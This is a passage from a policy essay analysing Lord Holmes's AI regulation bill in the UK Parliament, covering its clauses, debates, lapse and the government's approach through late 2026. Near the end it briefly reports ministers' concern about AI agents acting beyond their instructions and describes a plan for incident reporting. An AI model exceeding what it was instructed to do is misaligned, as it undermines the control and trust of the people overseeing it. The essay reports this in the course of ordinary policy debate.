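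Clause 5 would have left open the main dispute, which was whether AI companies must ask before they use a work or may use it until the owner objects. Clause 5(2) allowed regulations to treat consent as either "express (opt-in) or implied (opt-out)", and to make different rules for different cases. Suppose a photographer puts her pictures online and never hears that a company is training an image generator on them. The company could not use the pictures under an opt-in rule, but under an opt-out rule her silence could count as consent, although it is hard to see how that consent would be informed. Holmes left the choice to ministers, who could have chosen the opt-out rule that most artists feared.

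The assurance about copyright would not have helped the photographer much either. A company would have had to promise that it was complying with its existing obligations, but those obligations were themselves in dispute. Freyberg welcomed the bill's reference to informed consent, but said artists would have liked a specific clause on payment. The bill did not contain one, despite what Holmes said about paid-for use.

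The record of training data was probably more valuable. As Freyberg pointed out, no law required companies to reveal what they had trained their systems on, and artists can hardly object to a use they cannot discover. Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat spokesman, thought the bill's duties on training data and labelling would be "a major step forward" by themselves. But companies would have sent their records to the Authority, and the bill did not require it to publish them or answer artists' enquiries. The clause also did not mention training abroad, although Freyberg said most owners of popular image generators were in the United States. An Act of Parliament does not normally govern what companies do in other countries unless it makes this clear.

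The record would also have been a large burden on work unrelated to artists. A small company training software to predict rainfall from public weather data would have had to list that data and obtain informed consent to use it, even if no copyright was involved. Holmes thought AI itself could do the reporting efficiently. That may be true of the list, but software cannot give consent on people's behalf.

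The duty to label products met more resistance in the debate. Clause 5 required "clear and unambiguous health warnings", and Lord Ranger strongly advised the House not to start with these. He wanted the public to know where companies use AI, but thought the warnings would make it harder to work with industry and build confidence in the technology. "Health warnings" was a strange phrase to apply to a service such as a spam filter. If every product carries a warning, people may well stop reading them, including important ones, such as a warning on a medical app.

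Camrose objected that labelling and identification technology was at an early stage, and that nobody had proved any particular version workable on a large scale. This is a good reason not to require every AI-generated picture to carry an invisible mark that survives cropping and sharing. It is a poor objection to clause 5, which was mainly about telling customers that a product or service involved AI. A bank, for example, can disclose in a sentence on the form that software is assessing a loan application. Camrose's objection better fits Freyberg's request for labels on AI-generated images.

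Neither of them discussed what would happen when a customer refused consent. Banks use software to spot suspicious payments, and a fraudster would opt out. The bank might have been free to turn away anyone who refused, which would have left many customers with no real choice. Clause 5 left the consequences of refusal to the regulations.

The bill also left out most of the detail about audits. It required businesses to allow them but did not specify how often they would happen, who would pay, or whether anyone outside the business would see the results. Independent checking has remained a problem. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed independent verification of companies' safety claims among ten gaps in Britain's approach, although it focused on the most advanced AI models rather than businesses in general.

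### Public engagement

Clause 6 would have required the Authority to run a "meaningful, long-term" programme of public engagement about the opportunities and risks of AI, to consult the public on how best to do this, and to look at what other countries had tried. Holmes called this "probably the most important clause in the Bill". He argued that people needed to be able to ask what AI offered them and how it was affecting their lives, and that without this there was no basis for trust.

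Lord Holmes gave the example of Taiwan's Alignment Assemblies, in which members of the public deliberate about how AI should develop. He also thought government consultations should attract millions of responses, since computers could now analyse them. More responses would not necessarily show public opinion more accurately, because campaigns can organise them in bulk and the people most affected may never hear of the consultation. The organisers of an assembly can deal with these problems by choosing participants who resemble the population, but clause 6 did not require the Authority to use one.

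Ranger disliked the labels and the single authority, but he agreed with Holmes about public education and engagement, which he said would be the "critical role". Baroness Finlay of Llandaff, a crossbencher who works in medicine, said that people were already buying apps of unproven reliability to diagnose skin cancer. She told the House that "trust arrives on foot and leaves on horseback", and feared that bad experiences would turn patients against AI that could help them.

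Public engagement could have helped the Authority hear about such problems early. But no clause required the Authority or ministers to respond to what people told them, so someone in an assembly could have recommended a ban on unproven diagnostic apps and never received an answer.

### A rejected job applicant

Holmes's example of an AI system wrongly rejecting a job applicant shows how these clauses would have worked together. Suppose a recruitment firm with 12 staff buys software that ranks CVs and uses it to fill a vacancy for an employer. The software gives one applicant a low score because she spent four years caring for a parent, and the firm does not put her forward.

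Once ministers had made the regulations, one of the 12 staff would have had to act as AI officer and ensure that the firm used the software without bias. The officer could have compared the scores of applicants with and without career breaks, but would probably have had no access to the data behind the software. The officer's name would not have appeared in a strategic report, because the firm is not quoted. The firm is also almost certainly small, and BDO's *The strategic report* (2026) explains that small companies do not have to prepare one.

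The software's maker would have had to send the Authority a record of its training data. The recruitment firm would have had to do so only if it had helped to train the software, for example by feeding in the CVs of people it had placed before. The firm would also have had to allow an audit by an accredited auditor, who might have found the problem with career breaks. But the bill gave the applicant no right to demand an audit or to read one.

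The duty to warn customers and ask for their consent would not have covered the applicant either. The recruitment firm's customer is the employer that pays it, and the software maker's customer is the recruitment firm. The employer and the recruitment firm would both have received a label and a chance to refuse, while the applicant might never have learned that software had ranked her. Ministers could perhaps have written regulations that treated applicants as customers, but the ordinary meaning of the word does not include them.

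The applicant could still have used existing equality or data-protection law. At third reading Holmes complained that where no adequate law or regulator covered AI decisions, people had "no right of redress". His bill would not have given her that right, because its principle of contestability and redress bound only the Authority.

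## The government's refusal, the bill's passage and its lapse

Twenty peers spoke at second reading on Friday 22 March 2024. Of the 18 other than Holmes and the minister, Viscount Camrose, 14 welcomed the bill, including four Conservatives. Only Baroness Stowell said outright that she could not support it. Lord Vaizey preferred the government's approach, Lord Ranger was sceptical of many of the bill's specifics, and Labour's spokeswoman did not commit her party to it. The audience was a friendly one, though, because peers who attend a Friday debate on AI regulation are more likely than most to want it.

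### Whether it was too soon to legislate

Holmes thought Parliament knew enough to act. AI was already affecting decisions about jobs, loans and liver transplants. According to Hansard, he asked what peers would know "in, say, 12 months' time" about citizens' rights or consumer protection that they did not already know. He also said Britain no longer had to fear moving first, because the European Union had done so with an AI Act of 892 pages. A British law could set out principles and leave the courts to develop them case by case.

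Holmes cited the Electronic Trade Documents Act 2023 to show that Parliament could legislate for new technology. That Act gave electronic versions of certain trade documents the same legal force as paper ones. The comparison is weak because the Act solved a narrow problem that lawyers could describe precisely in advance, while Holmes wanted one law for every business that used AI.

The Earl of Erroll, a crossbencher, made a better argument. Nobody can be certain what an AI system has learned from its training, so he thought it hopeless to regulate methods and wanted the law to deal with outcomes, as it does with killing and theft. If he was right, Parliament did not need to understand the next generation of AI before legislating. But Holmes's bill was mostly about methods. It covered AI officers, training records, labels and audits, and created no new grounds for a harmed person to sue.

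Camrose replied that laws made too soon could be "ineffective against the risks", disproportionate or quickly out of date. The last objection was the weakest, because this was a framework bill that ministers could mostly have kept up to date by regulations. The objection about proportionality was much stronger, as clause 4 on AI officers showed. Whether the bill would have been ineffective depends on the risk.

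He also denied that the government was merely waiting, saying that existing regulators could act on AI immediately within their own remits and that ministers had asked key ones to publish their plans by 30 April. The regulators did so, and the government put the plans on one web page the next day. The Bishop of Worcester called this approach "observe first, intervene later" and doubted that voluntary arrangements would restrain companies that had repeatedly put profit before their users' safety.

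Holmes and Camrose were largely talking about different risks. When Camrose said that understanding had to mature, he meant understanding of the most capable AI systems, whose abilities were changing quickly and hard to predict. That is a decent reason to be careful about writing detailed rules for the companies building them, but unfair recruitment is an old problem, so it is a poor reason to put off helping a rejected job applicant. Holmes came close to saying this at third reading, when he said he found it strange that ministers had followed the Bletchley summit with only a voluntary code, and had then not legislated for the other kinds of AI already affecting people's lives.

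The minister conceded that every country would need to legislate once it understood the risks of the most capable AI systems, and that the developers of those systems might need binding rules. He said the government would publish an update on this later in the year. He also expected "having to introduce" a statutory duty on regulators to have due regard to the five principles, after a period without one. This was slightly firmer than the white paper's conditional promise.

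The government agreed that some legislation was coming. Lord Young of Cookham thought Holmes's top-down approach and the government's bottom-up one would eventually have to converge. But Camrose gave no date and no test for deciding when understanding had matured enough, so ministers could always say that it was still too soon.

Lord Fairfax suspected another motive, telling peers that some people thought ministers were afraid of upsetting the leading AI companies while the AI Safety Institute was gaining access to their models. He offered no direct evidence, but the institute did depend on the companies' cooperation, because no law required them to let it test their models.

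Baroness Twycross, who spoke for Labour in place of Lord Leong, accused ministers of veering between "extreme risk, extreme optimism and extreme delay". She said a Labour government would require safety reports from companies developing the most advanced AI, and would set up a regulatory innovation office to speed up regulators' decisions. She welcomed the principles behind the bill but said Labour remained "open-minded" about the solution, so the party had not promised to pass the bill or create its AI Authority.

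The Liberal Democrats were warmer. Lord Clement-Jones called the bill "a really good start", but wanted it to go further, with stricter rules for higher risks, additional rules for sectors such as finance, and a way for people to obtain redress. He doubted the government would adopt even Holmes's version.

### No committee stage, no vote and no Commons debate

At the end of the debate the House sent the bill to a committee of all its members. Viscount Chandos, a Labour supporter of the bill, had said he looked forward to addressing its details there, and Lord Empey had left the "minutiae" for then. On 24 April, as UK Parliament's record shows, Holmes told the House that nobody had tabled an amendment or asked to speak in committee. Peers agreed to skip the stage, so the committee never met.

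A month earlier, Baroness Kidron had wanted extra principles, Lord Freyberg a clause on payment for artists, and Lord Ranger the removal of the health warnings, but none of them tabled an amendment. The bill's supporters had good reason not to, because the House might not have found a day for a committee stage. Its opponents could rely on the government to stop it in the Commons. Skipping the committee stage shows that no peer was willing to obstruct the bill, but it also left the drafting mistake in clause 5 uncorrected and the term "relevant regulators" undefined.

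Third reading followed on 10 May, when the House made the usual privilege amendment. Holmes repeated his warning that businesses would follow the EU's AI Act if Britain did not legislate. Any British company with European customers was likely to do so whatever Parliament did, since selling in the EU would require it.

Leong, now back in the House, made a much stronger promise than Twycross had. According to Hansard, he said that a Labour government would "urgently introduce binding regulation" and establish the innovation office. He warned that the most powerful models could spread misinformation, undermine elections and help terrorists to build weapons. He supported the bill's principles and wished it well in the Commons, but again did not say that Labour would enact it.

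Camrose said that the government did not support the bill. It thought its non-statutory approach was "still the right one for now", but was not ruling out new law. He listed what ministers had done since March, including a planned criminal offence of making sexual deepfakes of adults without their consent and an agreement with the United States on testing AI. He preferred laws that, like the deepfake offence, each dealt with one specific harm.

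Empey objected that the prime minister had set out to lead the world on AI but had since lost momentum, while the European Union had "set out its stall". Camrose rejected this and pointed to the AI summit that Britain was about to co-host in Seoul. He saw "a real advantage to waiting for the right moment" and legislating for specific risks instead of passing a blanket law. The House then passed the bill without a vote and sent it to the Commons.

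Rishi Sunak called a general election 12 days later. The parliamentary session closed on 24 May 2024 before MPs had debated the bill or voted on it, so it lapsed. Parliament was dissolved on 30 May. The official record, last updated on 29 May, still shows the bill in the House of Lords, neither defeated nor withdrawn, and lists no Commons papers.

Holmes's bill would probably not have become law even without the election. It reached the Commons late and needed public money, so it had little chance there without ministers' support. At second reading, Kidron had suggested getting round this by putting the bill's contents into the government's own data protection bill, but the government's bill lapsed in the same week.

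### Labour's promise and Holmes's second attempt

Labour won the election on 4 July. In the King's Speech on 17 July, the new government said it would seek to legislate for the developers of the most powerful AI models. This proposal was much narrower than Holmes's bill and hardly overlapped with it, because the bill had no special rules for those models. Labour could have enacted everything it had announced without affecting recruitment software, for example.

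The government kept one of Leong's two promises by launching its Regulatory Innovation Office in 2024, but it published no AI bill. By the end of February 2025, ministers had put AI regulation "very firmly on the back burner", according to Computing's *Artificial Intelligence regulation bill introduced in House of Lords*.

Holmes reintroduced his bill the following week, on 4 March 2025. Whittaker describes it as the same bill Holmes introduced in November 2023. If so, in the intervening 15 months Holmes had neither exempted small firms from clause 4 nor addressed the Lords committee's complaint about ministers' powers to rewrite the bill. This suggests he still saw it mainly as a way to pressure the government. UK Parliament lists no stage after first reading, so peers never debated the second bill, and it lapsed when the session closed in spring 2026.

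On 17 November 2025 Holmes asked ministers when they would publish their consultation on AI legislation and when a bill would follow. The minister replied that she could not "confirm the timing of any such Bill" (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025). Holmes published a report on AI regulation in 2025 and then a one-page paper for parliamentarians, *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (2026), in which he wrote that a "wait and see" approach "can no longer be accepted". He does not appear to have introduced a third bill.

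The King's Speech in May 2026 contained no AI bill. On 4 June Holmes led a short debate on whether the country needed one, and told peers that young people were missing job shortlists without knowing that AI had rejected them. He had used almost the same example in March 2024. Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer, complained that his own government had replaced its plan for the most powerful models with a weaker approach (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

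The minister said that AI has so many uses that most systems should be regulated "at the point of use", by regulators who already know their sectors. Her argument and the measures she described were close to Camrose's. The government had written to 19 regulators in January 2026 to ask for their plans on AI, as its predecessor had done two years before. According to Westminster Brief, one peer asked what happens where no competent regulator exists. The minister did not answer that question, though she answered another about consistency between regulators.

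Lord Harper, a Conservative former minister, opposed a single AI regulator but wanted a short Act that would make existing regulators adopt a set of principles. Camrose, from the same party, had told peers to expect essentially this duty more than two years earlier, and Harper was still asking for it. This counts heavily against the argument for waiting, because ministers already had a modest, cheap proposal of their own that did not depend on predicting future technology.

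Lord Young of Acton, another Conservative, thought the companies were behaving well enough without new law. Anthropic, an American AI company, had given Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, access to its Claude Mythos model for testing. Young took this as evidence that companies have a commercial incentive to put safety first. He also feared that compliance costs would favour large firms over start-ups. Watson cited the same model to argue the opposite. Its developers had withheld it from the public because of its dangerous capabilities, but a company more interested in profit might not. Watson's argument was stronger, since one company's caution is weak evidence of what its competitors will do.

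### Calls for a law in autumn 2026

Attention had moved towards the most powerful AI systems. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The government said a ban was not the right approach, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that peers also called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems.

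On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of MPs and peers, made the call closest to Holmes's. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) recommended an AI bill and a single, independent AI oversight body. The committee found the existing law fragmented and said it applies mainly when somebody puts a system to use, which leaves responsibility with users instead of designers. Regulators cannot test AI systems before release or stop the release of dangerous ones. This contradicts Camrose's assurance that regulators could act within their existing remits, at least for harm that begins with a system's design.

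The committee agreed with Holmes that a law was needed, but wanted a very different bill. It would have prohibited some uses of AI, required advance approval for other high-risk systems, and placed fewer requirements on low-risk ones. Its oversight body, unlike Holmes's Authority, could have punished companies and would have been where people raised concerns. According to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026), the committee made 20 recommendations and ministers had two months to respond.

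Ministers then made much narrower plans, which Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, explained on 12 October in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). He wrote that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, were increasingly able to act on their own, and that the government had to prepare for incidents in which they went beyond their instructions. He was considering how to cover such risks in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill to protect essential services such as health, energy and water. One possibility was the reporting of near misses.

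A week later the government tabled an amendment to that bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it would help ministers find out how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent a recurrence. Regulations and a consultation with industry would follow. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical article, described very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms anywhere in the world. Ministers were now passing an outline first and working out the details later, as Holmes had proposed in 2023.

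These events partly support Camrose's position. He had wanted to wait and then legislate for specific risks, and agents acting beyond their instructions became a pressing concern only after Holmes had written his bill. An Act based on Holmes's bill would not have required companies to report such incidents or let anyone halt a dangerous release. On 18 November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed both omissions among the gaps in Britain's approach. It also noted that the country still had no legislative framework for the most advanced AI, and that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee the AI Security Institute access to new models before release.

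But Camrose's approach also depended on Parliament acting quickly once the risks became clear. The cyber bill had been in development for more than five years, as Martin (2026) reported in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, and ministers proposed the AI amendment only when the bill was already in its second House. Waiting until a risk is well understood can therefore mean waiting several more years for the law, unless ministers happen to have a suitable bill under way. Ministers learned very little from the delay about the ordinary harms that Holmes described, and after 30 months there was still no good answer to his question about what they would know in 12 months.

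MPs considered the Lords' amendments to the cyber bill on 24 November, and the Lords were due to return to it on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The bill is about the security of essential services and their suppliers, and would not help a job applicant find out why software had rejected her.
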